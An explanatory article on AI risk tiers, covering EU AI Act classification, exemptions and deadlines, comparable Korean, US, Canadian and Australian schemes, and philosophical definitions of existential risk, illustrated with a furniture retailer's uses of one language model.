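# How uses of generative AI are sorted by risk, and why existential risk is often handled separately

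## What is a risk tier, and what counts as existential risk?

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound or computer code on request. Governments and companies often manage its dangers by sorting its uses into risk tiers, which are categories with duties or safeguards set in advance. Suppose a furniture retailer pays for access to a large language model, a program trained on huge quantities of text to produce more text. The marketing team uses it to draft an advertisement, and the personnel team uses it to rank applicants for a warehouse job. A regulator would leave the advertisement largely alone but attach heavy duties to the ranking, even though both teams use the same model.

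A model's mistakes can do more harm when it ranks job applicants than when it writes advertisements. A clumsy advertisement loses a few sales, and someone can quickly rewrite it. A bad ranking can keep an applicant from getting a job. The applicant may never learn that software was involved, and the same fault will recur at the next vacancy.

EU lawmakers reasoned similarly when they listed recruitment among the high-risk uses in the EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. The category includes systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates, according to the text at artificialintelligenceact.eu. The lawmakers' stated reason, reproduced by Legal Nodes, is that such systems can appreciably affect people's livelihoods and career prospects. The duties include bias testing and human oversight, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *What the EU AI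 Act Means for Staffing Businesses* (2026), and apply from December 2027, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*. By contrast, *Risk levels*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists spam filters and personalised product suggestions among the many applications that present no particular risk.

Small changes in how a system is used can change its risk tier. The retailer's advertisement was for chairs, but a system that targets job advertisements at chosen social media users counts as high-risk in a worked example from the European Commission, the EU's executive body. Angene (2026), in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, reads the Commission's draft guidance as covering tools that materially influence a hiring decision, even when a manager makes the final decision. The law firm Arthur Cox explains that human involvement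 does not change the system's purpose.

How do regulators and companies make risk tiers, and what happens to harms that do not fit them? Human extinction is the extreme example of a harm that fits badly, and official documents often handle it separately.

### Risk, matrices and tiers

Article 3 of the Act, as the European Commission publishes it, defines risk as the combination of the probability that a harm occurs and the severity of that harm. The probability, or likelihood, means little unless it is given for a period or a number of uses. Severity is how bad the harm would be if it happened. A harm can be very likely but minor. For example, a language model will almost certainly produce an awkward sentence this week, but almost nobody will suffer for it.

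*Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026) divides risk assessment into identifying sources of harm (risk identification) and then estimating how likely and severe the harms are (risk analysis). Many organisations record the result in a risk matrix, a table with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. Each cell gives a risk level, so a harm that is "likely" and "minor" might be rated "medium".

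An assessor uses a matrix to rate a particular case, whereas a tier assigns duties to a whole class of cases before anyone has looked at the individual ones. EU lawmakers judged nearly all recruitment software at once, so the retailer's ranking tool starts in the high-risk tier however carefully its makers built it, unless one of the Act's exceptions applies. This makes tiers predictable and fairly easy to apply, but also crude, since a tool that ranks forty people a year can be in the same tier as one that ranks forty million.

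Safeguards usually reduce a risk without eliminating it, and the risk that remains is called residual risk. The retailer might test its rankings for bias against older applicants and have a recruiter read the rejected files, but some good candidates would still be wrongly rejected. Teichmann's *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* centers its analysis of the law on residual risk and what precautions are reasonable. Someone has to decide whether the residual risk is acceptable, and a high tier does not determine that by itself.

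The European Parliament's earlier draft of the Act, which Digital Policy Alert preserves, defined "significant risk" by the severity, intensity, probability and duration of the effects, and by the people they could reach. Article 3 of the final Act does not define the term. An assessor can still consider duration and reach, but only as part of "severity", so that one word has to cover a lot when the harms are most extreme.

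### The use, the system and the model

A regulator could attach a tier to the retailer's use of the software, to the finished software, or to the model inside it. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an AI model consists of trained parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts, and the architecture that arranges them. An AI system is the model plus other components, including an interface that takes inputs and returns outputs. The use is what somebody does with the system. The Act's closest term is "intended purpose", which means the use the provider intends, as described in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents.

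The distinction between model, system and use rarely mattered for older software. A credit-scoring program scores credit, so one tier can cover all three. The distinction matters more for generative models, because one model may serve thousands of uses, most of which its developer has never seen. *Recital 99*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives large generative models as the typical example of a general-purpose AI model, which can competently do many different tasks and which other firms can build into their own products.

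A model with many uses is hard to assign to a single tier. If it takes the tier of its most dangerous use, a retailer using it to write garden-chair advertisements has the same duties as a company using it for recruitment. If regulators look only at uses, nobody has to examine the faults and abilities that the model brings to every product built on it. For example, a model with enough knowledge of virology to help someone make a pathogen has that knowledge in any company's product, and a retailer with no virologists is badly placed to discover it.

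EU lawmakers responded by regulating both general-purpose models and AI systems. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 97* calls for a definition of general-purpose models that distinguishes them from AI systems, for legal certainty. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* (2024) describes the result as a separate chapter for models, with the ordinary tiers still covering systems, including general-purpose ones.

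A general-purpose chatbot is a finished system, but it is hard to place in this scheme because its maker may sell it for nearly any purpose, including recruitment. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, as DLA Piper (2026) reads them, a broadly marketed multi-purpose system would be presumed to have high-risk purposes unless its provider has clearly and consistently excluded them. A line in the terms of service may not be enough. AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with some independence, are easier to place than their novelty suggests. The Commission expects that an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and count as a system because it has an interface, so the rules for models and the rules for systems can both apply.

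Two disputes show why the boundary between an AI model and the system built around it needs care. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of an application called AlienChat of producing obscene material. The court put the fault in the components they had built around the model. In Italy in 2023, the data protection authority stopped ChatGPT, the chatbot from the American company OpenAI, over the personal data used to train its model. The service returned after OpenAI added disclosures to the system, though the data may have remained embedded in the model. The law also defines models less often than systems. Sun and colleagues counted 43 definitions of "AI model" and 83 of "AI system" and related terms.

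### The ladder of severity

The harms so far have been fairly small. Severity ranges from one rejected applicant to human extinction, and writers disagree on what to call the more severe harms. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) gathered 1,612 risks from 65 existing classifications and found that different authors used the same labels, including "existential risks", to mean different things.

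*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sorts risks into three tiers by severity. The lowest tier covers individual and local harms, such as a biased hiring decision or a failure that cuts off a region's electricity. Catastrophic risks affect roughly a tenth of the world's population across a wide area, but people can eventually recover. Existential risks, the highest tier, are those from which humanity would never regain its full potential.

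There is no agreed threshold for catastrophic risk, so an estimate of it means little unless its author states the threshold used. Goff (2025), reporting a scheme by Turchin and Denkenberger, sets the threshold for a global catastrophe at a billion deaths or more. Grey and Segerie count people affected, which is a much looser test. One of their examples is the 1918 influenza pandemic, which killed 50 to 100 million people. That is well under a tenth of the world's population at the time, so the example only works if the sick and the bereaved count as well as the dead.

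For the top rung most writers go back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) placed risks on a grid. One axis is scope, the size of the population at risk. It runs from personal through local and global to trans-generational, which covers many generations, and pan-generational, which covers all or almost all future ones. The other axis is severity, or how badly the people in that population fare, and it has three values: imperceptible, endurable and crushing. Some of his examples:

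| Example | Scope | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of one hair | Personal | Imperceptible |
| Stolen car | Personal | Endurable |
| Recession in one country | Local | Endurable |
| Genocide | Local | Crushing |
| Short-lived global tyranny | Global | Crushing |

Existential risks are in the corner of Bostrom's grid where severity is crushing and scope is pan-generational. The grid resembles a risk matrix, but a risk matrix has likelihood on one axis. Bostrom treated likelihood as a third dimension and split what a regulator would call severity into how many people are affected and how badly.

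Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that threatens either the early extinction of the intelligent life that began on Earth or a drastic and permanent loss of its potential. Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, defines existential risks more briefly as those that "threaten the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". That potential could be lost through extinction, but Ord also includes a collapse of civilisation from which nobody can rebuild and a surviving civilisation locked into some terrible form. A new dark age would not qualify if people could recover from it. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, regards Bostrom's and Ord's definitions as essentially equivalent.

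### Permanence and the number of deaths

An existential catastrophe is more than a very large accident, as a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, quoted by Bostrom, illustrates. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people see the greater difference between peace and the 99 per cent war, but he held that the step from 99 to 100 per cent was very much worse. With eight billion people alive, that step adds 80 million deaths to 7.92 billion, or about one per cent, but it also prevents everyone who would have lived afterwards from existing.

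Bostrom estimated the size of that loss. If the Earth can support a billion people for another billion years, and a life lasts about a century, about 10<sup>16</sup> lives are still to come, over a million times the number of people alive today. This measure of the loss values future lives as highly as present ones, which Bostrom acknowledges is a moral assumption.

So a death toll alone cannot identify an existential catastrophe. A war that killed 99 per cent of people would be the worst event in history, but it would not count as an existential catastrophe if the survivors rebuilt. A permanent worldwide dictatorship could count even if it killed comparatively few people.

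Permanence is harder to pin down than it looks, because nobody can be certain that a loss will last for ever. Greaves imagines a global dictatorship with a one per cent chance of overthrow. If "potential" meant the best future that remains possible, this regime would have destroyed very little, since a good future is still possible. That seems the wrong verdict. Greaves prefers to work with expected value, the average value of the possible futures weighted by their probabilities. Roughly, an event *C* is an existential catastrophe when

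*E*(before) − *E*(given *C*) > *α* × [*E*(before) − *E*(given extinction)]

where *E* is the expected value of the future and *α* is a large fraction, perhaps 50 or 90 per cent. Say the future was worth 100 units before the takeover, and that both extinction and a lasting dictatorship are worth nothing. If an overthrow would restore the whole 100, a one per cent chance of it leaves an expected value of 1. The takeover has destroyed 99 units out of 100 and counts as existential under either value of *α*. The formula would also admit a brief episode of suffering on an astronomical scale, after which life returned to normal, and for that reason Greaves considers adding permanence as a separate condition.

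*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that Bostrom's typology puts planetary-scale violence in a lesser category and excludes genocide from existential risk by definition. The objection has some force against Bostrom, who holds that an existential risk is more serious than any other kind of risk with the same probability, but less against the term itself, which people can use for permanent losses without agreeing that recoverable ones deserve less attention. Greaves also notes that some moral theories do not treat early extinction as enormously bad, though their supporters may still want a word that covers a permanent tyranny.

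The permanence condition also changes what a safeguard has to do. If the retailer's ranking tool proves unfair, its provider can correct or withdraw it, and the Act requires providers to gather experience from a system's use partly for that purpose. Some applicants may have lost a job they should have had, but the next round of hiring can be fairer. Ord argues that people have to rely on foresight with existential risks, because they could not recover from a first failure and try again.

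## How does the law sort uses of generative AI into tiers?

Legal tiers mostly deal with harms people can recover from, such as a lost job or a refused loan. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an online summary of the EU law, divides AI systems into four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, limited, and minimal or none.

The EU AI Act has a list of banned practices (Article 5), a test for high-risk systems (Article 6) and a set of disclosure duties (Article 50). Uses covered by none of these form the lowest tier. The tiers can overlap. For example, a chatbot that interviews job applicants has to meet the high-risk rules and also let applicants know that they are talking to a machine.

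Most duties under the Act fall on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer uses the system professionally. The Act excludes some systems, including those that serve only military, defence or national security purposes, as the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. A system built solely to choose bombing targets therefore has no tier, even if it could do great damage.

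### Banned practices

The Commission counts nine banned practices. Eight have been illegal since February 2025:

- harmful manipulation and deception
- harmful exploitation of people's vulnerabilities
- social scoring
- assessing or predicting the risk that an individual will commit a crime
- untargeted scraping of the internet or CCTV to build facial recognition databases
- emotion recognition in workplaces and schools
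- biometric categorisation to deduce certain protected characteristics
- live remote biometric identification by police in public places

Several of these bans have exceptions. For example, police may use live biometric identification to search for missing people.

The ban on manipulation is the one a company with a chatbot is most likely to encounter. Article 5 bans systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if the technique appreciably impairs their ability to make an informed decision and the resulting decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. An advertisement that flatters someone into buying a chair they don't need is manipulative in the everyday sense, but the purchase is unlikely to count as significant harm.

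Lawmakers added the ninth ban in July 2026, after the spread of "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act to ban AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026. The ban covers intimate imagery only if it realistically depicts an identifiable person who has not explicitly consented. Cartoonish images and medical simulations made with consent fall outside the ban.

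A provider breaks the new rules by selling a system intended to make such material. It also breaks them if the system's design makes the material a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks adequate safeguards. The European Parliament and Council give refusal training, output filters and abuse detection as examples of safeguards. A deployer breaks the rules only by using a system for the purpose of making the material.

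So one image generator could be legal and another illegal, even with the same customers and advertised purpose, because only the first has working filters. This tier is therefore not based purely on use. The provider also has to consider what its system can do, including things it never wanted anyone to do with it.

### The two routes to high risk

The Act allows high-risk systems but imposes heavy duties on their providers and deployers. Before selling one, a provider must assess whether it conforms to the Act, declare that it does, affix the CE mark and register the system in an EU database (Data Protection Report, *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?*, 2026). Deployers must assign competent people to oversee the system and, in many cases, tell the people it affects that AI is involved.

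One way a system can be high-risk is if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by the EU product safety laws listed in Annex I, and that product needs a third-party conformity assessment. Medical devices and lifts are typical examples of such products. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) describes software that optimises combustion in a household gas appliance. Under the Commission's draft guidance, this software is a safety component because a failure could cause an explosion or produce carbon monoxide, though its maker may think of it as an efficiency feature.

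In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council narrowed this route. A system used solely for convenience or efficiency no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The gas software would apparently still count, since its failure would create such a danger. Lawmakers also moved machinery out of the Act's main high-risk regime, and the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028.

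Generative AI more often reaches the high-risk tier through Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
- employment and the management of workers
- essential private and public services
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- justice and democratic processes

To be high-risk, a system in one of these areas must serve one of the specific uses that Annex III lists for that area. For employment, these include recruiting people, deciding on promotion or dismissal, and monitoring performance. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) count refusing a leave request among these uses, but not choosing when workers take lunch within an assigned shift.

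### Intended purpose, human reviewers and agents

The Commission published the draft guidelines on 19 May 2026, more than three months after the legal deadline of 2 February. Consultation closed on 23 June, and the Commission does not appear to have adopted a final version by early October. Even a final version would not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The draft predates the July amendments, so its passages on safety components need some revision.

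Under the draft, whether a broadly marketed assistant is presumed to have high-risk purposes depends on how its maker presents it overall. The European Commission would consider the instructions, contracts, advertising and technical documents together. A maker therefore cannot exclude recruitment by forbidding it in the terms of service if its sales video shows a recruiter using the product.

This affects who has the provider's duties. Suppose the furniture retailer from the earlier example uses a general-purpose assistant to sift CVs. If the assistant's maker has not properly ruled out recruitment as a use, the assistant is already high-risk and its maker is the provider. If the maker has ruled it out, the retailer changes the system's purpose and can become the provider, even though it has written no code. Data Protection Report warns that companies that build an agent for sifting CVs or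 managing performance can also become providers.

Excluding high-risk uses can also reduce the original provider's work. When a customer becomes the new provider, the original provider normally has to cooperate, and the July amendments specify that this can include handing over technical documentation, disclosing known failure modes and giving access for testing. The European Parliament and Council kept the Act's exception for an original provider that has clearly specified that its system should not be turned into a high-risk one. A retailer that ignores the exclusion would have to prove the safety of a model it did not build, possibly without the original provider's help.

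The European Commission treats human oversight as one of the duties for high-risk systems, so adding a human reviewer does not move a system out of that tier. The reviewer's role can still help show that the system performs only a minor task, which matters for the exemptions below.

Providers also cannot avoid the high-risk tier by splitting a system into small parts. If several components together materially influence a decision about someone, the Commission would classify them as a single system. It would treat agents the same way when their linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. For example, one agent might extract applicants' work histories, another compare them with the vacancy and a third draft a shortlist. Extraction alone might be exempt, but the three together would be high-risk.

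The draft is less clear about harmless components of an agentic system. One paragraph lets genuinely separable functions keep their exemption, but a later one could be read as denying it to any part of an interconnected agentic system. A narrower reading of the later paragraph makes more sense, because otherwise an interview scheduler could become high-risk just because an agent operates it. The final guidelines will need to settle which reading applies.

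### Exemptions and profiling

Article 6(3) lets providers exempt some Annex III systems from the high-risk tier. The system has to meet at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as detecting duplicate documents.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed, for instance by polishing the language of a finished text.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the original assessment without proper human review.
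- It performs a preparatory task, such as indexing files before somebody assesses them.

The reasoning is that these systems do not materially influence decisions. In the draft, the Commission says that the conditions should be read narrowly because they are exceptions to rules protecting fundamental rights. Recruitment software shows how fine the distinctions can be:

| Tool | Status under the draft | Main reason |
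|---|---|---|
| Scores applicants' answers and ranks them for interview | High-risk | It evaluates candidates |
| Writes a job description from qualifications that a recruiter has chosen | Exempt | Narrow procedural task |
| Decides which qualifications the job requires | High-risk | It can affect who gets the job |
| Organises CVs in a searchable database | Exempt | It does not judge the applicants |
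| Schedules interviews | Exempt | Its role is purely logistical |
| Looks for bias in past hiring, using anonymised records | Exempt | It examines completed decisions |
| Helps an applicant tailor a CV | Outside Annex III | The applicant controls it, not the employer |

The four conditions do not exempt a system that profiles people. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their performance at work, health, reliability or likely behaviour. Listing applicants by age is not necessarily profiling, but predicting which applicants will stay longest is.

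A hiring tool can be ineligible for an exemption because it profiles people other than the applicants. The European Commission describes a hypothetical tool that checks a company's hiring for unusual decisions and also evaluates the personal characteristics of the company's interviewers. That check might qualify for an exemption on its own, but the tool as a whole would not, because it profiles the interviewers.

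Providers decide for themselves whether an exemption applies. They have to document their assessment and register the system, though the European Parliament and Council simplified the registration form in July. National authorities can demand the assessment, reclassify the system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules. But without complaints or inspections, a provider's mistake could go uncorrected for a long time.

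### Dates and delays

The duties for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. They blamed late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

A provider that follows the harmonised standards is presumed to comply with the Act. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The updated briefing lists only one harmonised standard published by October 2026, on quality management. So the Act has set the tiers, but the detailed rules for companies in them are still incomplete.

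A provider that lawfully put a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date can also keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. An unfair ranking tool sold to the retailer in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the high-risk rules for years, although data protection and equality law would still apply.

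### Disclosure duties and the remainder

Article 50 addresses a different problem, that people may not know they are dealing with AI. Providers must design chatbots so that users know they are talking to a machine, unless that is obvious. Providers of generative systems must also mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect. Deployers must disclose deepfakes (realistic fabricated or altered images, audio or video) and some AI-written text on matters of public interest. The text is exempt if somebody has reviewed it and a person or organisation takes editorial responsibility for it.

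Most of these duties took effect on 2 August 2026. Systems on the market by then have until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output. The Slovenian regulator AKOS notes in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* that this extra time does not apply to the disclosure duties for chatbots and deepfakes.

All other uses fall into a large remaining category. European Parliament Research describes this category as not regulated, which is slightly too strong, because providers and deployers of any AI system within the Act's scope must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. The July amendments softened this duty, and companies do not have to guarantee that any employee reaches a particular level of understanding. Consumer, copyright and data protection law also apply whatever the tier.

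### One model in four tiers

The retailer could use the same language model in all four tiers. Suppose its fourth product is a sales chatbot that poses as an independent debt adviser and tells customers in financial difficulty that the store's expensive credit will clear their debts. Some sign up and lose their savings. This would probably count as prohibited manipulation, because the deception leads people into a financially ruinous decision.

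| Use | Tier | Main consequence | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing furniture advertisements | Minimal risk | No special duty for the retailer, but the system's provider must mark synthetic text | August 2026, or December 2026 for older systems |
| Answering customers' questions | Disclosure | Customers must know that it is a machine | August 2026 |
| Screening CVs | High risk | Conformity assessment, documentation and human oversight | December 2027 |
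| Posing as a debt adviser | Prohibited | Nobody may supply or use it | February 2025 |

Every row uses the same technology, and a few lines of instructions might be enough to turn the customer chatbot into the false adviser. Less sinister changes can also alter the tier. If the retailer used its chatbot to assess whether customers could afford to pay in instalments, the chatbot could become a high-risk credit-scoring system. Somebody in the company therefore has to notice when a tool's use changes, which is harder with a chatbot than with software that has only one function.

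### Adding a use to the high-risk list

The high-risk list in Annex III is exhaustive, but the Commission reviews it every year and can add uses without a new Act of Parliament and Council. Article 7 sets two conditions. The new use has to belong to one of the eight existing areas, and its risk to health, safety or fundamental rights has to be at least as great as that of the uses already listed. In judging this, the Commission must consider:

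- the system's intended purpose
- how widely people use it or are likely to use it
- the kind and amount of data it processes, especially sensitive personal data
- how autonomously it acts and whether a person can override it
- any harm it has already caused, or serious concerns about future harm
- how intense the harm could be, how many people it could affect and whether it would fall disproportionately on one group
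- how far people depend on the outcome, for instance because they cannot reasonably opt out
- any imbalance of power between those people and the deployer, including vulnerability due to age or circumstances
- how easily somebody could correct or reverse the outcome
- the size and likelihood of the benefits
- how well existing law already prevents the harm or compensates for it

The retailer's CV screener scores badly on several of these. Applicants depend on the result, know much less than the employer about how it was reached, and can seldom refuse the screening without giving up their chance at the job. Under the law, outcomes that harm health, safety or fundamental rights do not count as easily reversible, even if an applicant might eventually win a complaint.

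Article 7 gives no formula for combining the criteria. A moderate harm to millions of people could outrank a severe harm to a few hundred, or the reverse. The Commission has to argue for its conclusion, and Parliament or the Council can object to the addition before it takes effect.

The Commission can add uses under Article 7 only if they fall within the eight areas. A chatbot that helps someone design a pathogen fits none of them, so the Commission could not add that use even if it considered the danger enormous. EU lawmakers addressed such dangers mainly in the separate rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk.

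### South Korea and the US government

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, has a similar category of "high-impact" AI. A system falls into this category if it is used in a listed field, such as energy, health care, hiring or lending, and could significantly affect life, safety or basic rights. Companies assess whether their own systems qualify and can ask the science ministry to confirm the result. The Act has separate notice and labelling duties for generative AI. Unlike the EU's Act, it has no list of banned practices.

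The US federal rule is narrower because it governs only government agencies' use of AI. Memorandum M-25-21, issued by the White House's Office of Management and Budget in April 2025, classifies AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. It lists uses that agencies should presume to be high-impact, but an agency can rebut the presumption for a particular system. Agencies had a year to introduce safeguards, including testing before deployment, impact assessments and human oversight. They were to stop using noncompliant systems unless they obtained a waiver.

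The phrase "principal basis" could matter in practice. Suppose a recruiter gives an AI score the same weight as an interview and two references. In a US agency, officials might conclude that the score was not a principal basis for the decision. Under the Commission's draft, a recruitment system is high-risk if it appreciably influences the process, so this one would very likely qualify. The furniture retailer has no duties under the US memorandum because it is a private company.

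### Are fixed lists really based on risk?

In *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Martin Ebers supports risk-based regulation but argues that important parts of the AI Act are not risk-based. He objects that lawmakers fixed broad categories in advance instead of requiring an assessment of each system's risk. He also says they relied on limited empirical evidence and failed to weigh benefits against risks.

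The European Commission's reading of Article 6(3) partly supports his view. In its draft, the Commission says there is no assessment of significant risk beyond the four conditions for exemption. So a company with strong evidence that its CV-ranking tool is fairer than human recruiters could not use that evidence to leave the high-risk tier. Under Article 7, the Commission does consider benefits and past harms, but only when it revises the list of high-risk uses.

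Defenders of the lists reply that the lists provide legal certainty. A company can find out before building a recruitment tool that it will probably be high-risk, and the answer is the same throughout the EU. With case-by-case assessment, the company would have to estimate the risk itself, with an obvious interest in a low estimate, and hope that the regulator agreed. The lists also spare regulators from examining every tool before deciding which duties apply.

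Most ordinary cases are easy to classify. Few people reading the Act would doubt that ranking applicants is a listed use, or that writing advertisements for chairs is not. Some uncertainty remains, though. The Commission's draft devotes well over a hundred pages to Annex III, and providers still have to judge whether a tool "materially influences" a decision.

Ebers's criticism is strongest where systems with the same purpose differ greatly in the harm they can do. A list works better for familiar uses, where lawmakers have a fair idea of what goes wrong and a somewhat crude classification does little harm. Ebers thinks the Act's own tools, including guidelines and revisions of the lists, could bring it closer to a truly risk-based approach. But assessing each system individually would require credible estimates of how severe its harms could be and how often they would occur.

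## How are severity and likelihood scored?

Canada and Australia require officials to assess individual government AI systems, so both have had to turn vague ideas about harm into scores. The EU AI Act defines risk in terms of probability and severity, but the European Commission has published no method for calculating it, as Gasiola, Cen and Zufall note in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026).

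A government agency might build a chatbot on a commercial language model to advise people about disability and housing benefits. People would describe their circumstances, and the chatbot would tell them which benefits they seem to qualify for and draft a preliminary assessment for a benefits officer. The main danger is bad advice. The chatbot might tell someone who is entitled to housing benefit that they don't qualify, so they never apply and fall behind on the rent.

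### Canada's questionnaire

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a compulsory questionnaire for federal systems that make administrative decisions or help officials make them. This chatbot drafts assessments as well as explaining published rules, so it is a partly automated decision system. A chatbot that only explained the rules might not need the questionnaire. The department would complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before launch, then publish the final results.

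Answers to 65 questions add points for risk:

| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| Total | 65 | 169 |

Another 41 questions cover safeguards, such as consultation, audit trails and privacy protection, and are worth up to 77 points in total. A department that earns at least 80 per cent of those points (62 or more) has 15 per cent deducted from its risk score. A department with fewer points gets no deduction.

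The final score, as a percentage of 169, determines the impact level:

| Level | Definition | Score |
|---|---|---|
| I | Little to no impact | 0% to 25% |
| II | Moderate impact | 26% to 50% |
| III | High impact | 51% to 75% |
| IV | Very high impact | 76% to 100% |

Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the level determines many of the department's duties. Level I requirements are light. For example, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for an employment insurance system, which scored 30 points under an older version of the questionnaire, list no peer review or special notice to clients. Projects at Levels II, III and IV need peer review, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, and the requirements for reviewers depend on the level. Higher levels also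 require more human involvement in decisions. Irigoyen and colleagues summarise Level IV as requiring external peer review, plain-language explanations, live human override and yearly recertification. Every level requires legal consultation, monitoring of outcomes and a way for people to challenge decisions.

The wording of the questions is in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025). A department might answer some of them like this for the benefits chatbot:

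| Subject | Possible answers | Benefits chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Reversibility of impacts | Reversible; likely reversible; difficult to reverse; irreversible | Likely reversible |
| Duration of impacts | Brief; some months; years; perpetual | Some months |
| Effect on economic interests | Little to no; moderate; high; very high | High |
| Effect on health and well-being | Little to no; moderate; high; very high | Moderate |
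| Service to equity-denied groups, who face systemic disadvantage | Yes; no | Yes |
| Share of clients affected | Five bands from 0–25% to 100%; unknown | 26–50% |

The department would also have to report that the chatbot handles personal information and that its reasoning is hard to explain. One question is whether the model is "generative", but the examples given are linear discriminant analysis and naïve Bayes, statistical methods much older than chatbots. These examples may confuse an official who knows the word only from news about ChatGPT.

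The Secretariat's guide gives the maximum points for each area but not the points for each answer, so this example assumes that the chatbot scores 90 points in total. This is 53 per cent of the maximum, which puts it at Level III. If its safeguards earned at least 62 points, the score would fall to 76.5, or 45 per cent, and the chatbot would be at Level II. Carrying out the measures that a level requires does not by itself lower the level. The department has to complete a new assessment with updated information.

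Very little of this measures likelihood. Officials estimate how bad the effects of a decision may be and how long they could last, but the 2025 questions do not require them to give an error rate. A few questions relate indirectly to likelihood, such as whether the training data contain biases. Still, a chatbot that gives wrong advice once in ten conversations could get the same score as one that does so once in ten thousand.

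### Australia's risk table

Australian officials rate likelihood and severity separately. The Digital Transformation Agency, which sets rules for government technology, has given agencies until 15 December 2026 to start assessing all AI uses covered by its policy. Under its *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025), the policy covers any AI that the public might deal with directly without human review, which would include the benefits chatbot. Unlike EU lawmakers, the agency does not treat recruitment or law enforcement as automatically high-risk, but it advises officials to consider such uses carefully.

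Officials consider eight kinds of risk. For each one, they choose a consequence (the Digital Transformation Agency's word for severity) and a likelihood, then look up the rating in a matrix. The matrix below is from the agency's *Risk assessment for use of AI*, an earlier policy page. The percentages are from its *Risk consequence rating advice*, which accompanied a 2024 pilot, so the current cut-offs may differ.

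| Likelihood | Insignificant | Minor | Moderate | Major | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain (91% and above) | Medium | Medium | High | High | High |
| Likely (61–90%) | Medium | Medium | Medium | High | High |
| Possible (31–60%) | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |
| Unlikely (5–30%) | Low | Low | Medium | Medium | High |
| Rare (less than 5%) | Low | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |

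The Digital Transformation Agency's *Appendix* to the current guidance describes each consequence level for each kind of risk. For harm to people, "minor" means isolated incidents that mildly affect the public, "moderate" means noticeable negative effects, and "major" means significant harm with distress and potentially lasting damage. "Severe" means widespread, profound harm to broad segments of the public.

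A team assessing the benefits chatbot might reach these ratings:

| Risk | Consequence | Likelihood | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorer access to services | Moderate | Possible | Medium |
| Unfair discrimination | Moderate | Unlikely | Medium |
| Stereotyping | Minor | Unlikely | Low |
| Harm to people, businesses or the environment | Major | Possible | High |
| Loss of privacy | Minor | Possible | Medium |
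| Security of sensitive data | Minor | Unlikely | Low |
| Security flaws in the system | Moderate | Unlikely | Medium |
| Damage to public confidence | Moderate | Possible | Medium |

The harm rating is the most debatable. Most people who received bad advice would probably lose some money and get it back later, which seems moderate, but a few could lose their homes. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Inherent risk assessment* tells officials to choose the higher rating when they are uncertain or disagree. It also sets the overall rating to the highest of the eight, so a single high rating makes the chatbot high-risk.

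These ratings describe inherent risk, before the team adds any new safeguards. If all eight had been low, a senior official could have approved the chatbot without further assessment. A medium or high rating leads to a fuller assessment, and a high overall rating brings additional requirements.

Canada and Australia have opposite rules for scoring a question when the answer is uncertain. A Canadian department that does not know the answer must choose the option with the lowest score, so missing information can make a system look safer. In Australia, a team that is unsure must choose the higher rating. The Australian rule seems better for avoiding harm, though it could create a lot of extra paperwork for a team that knows little about a harmless system.

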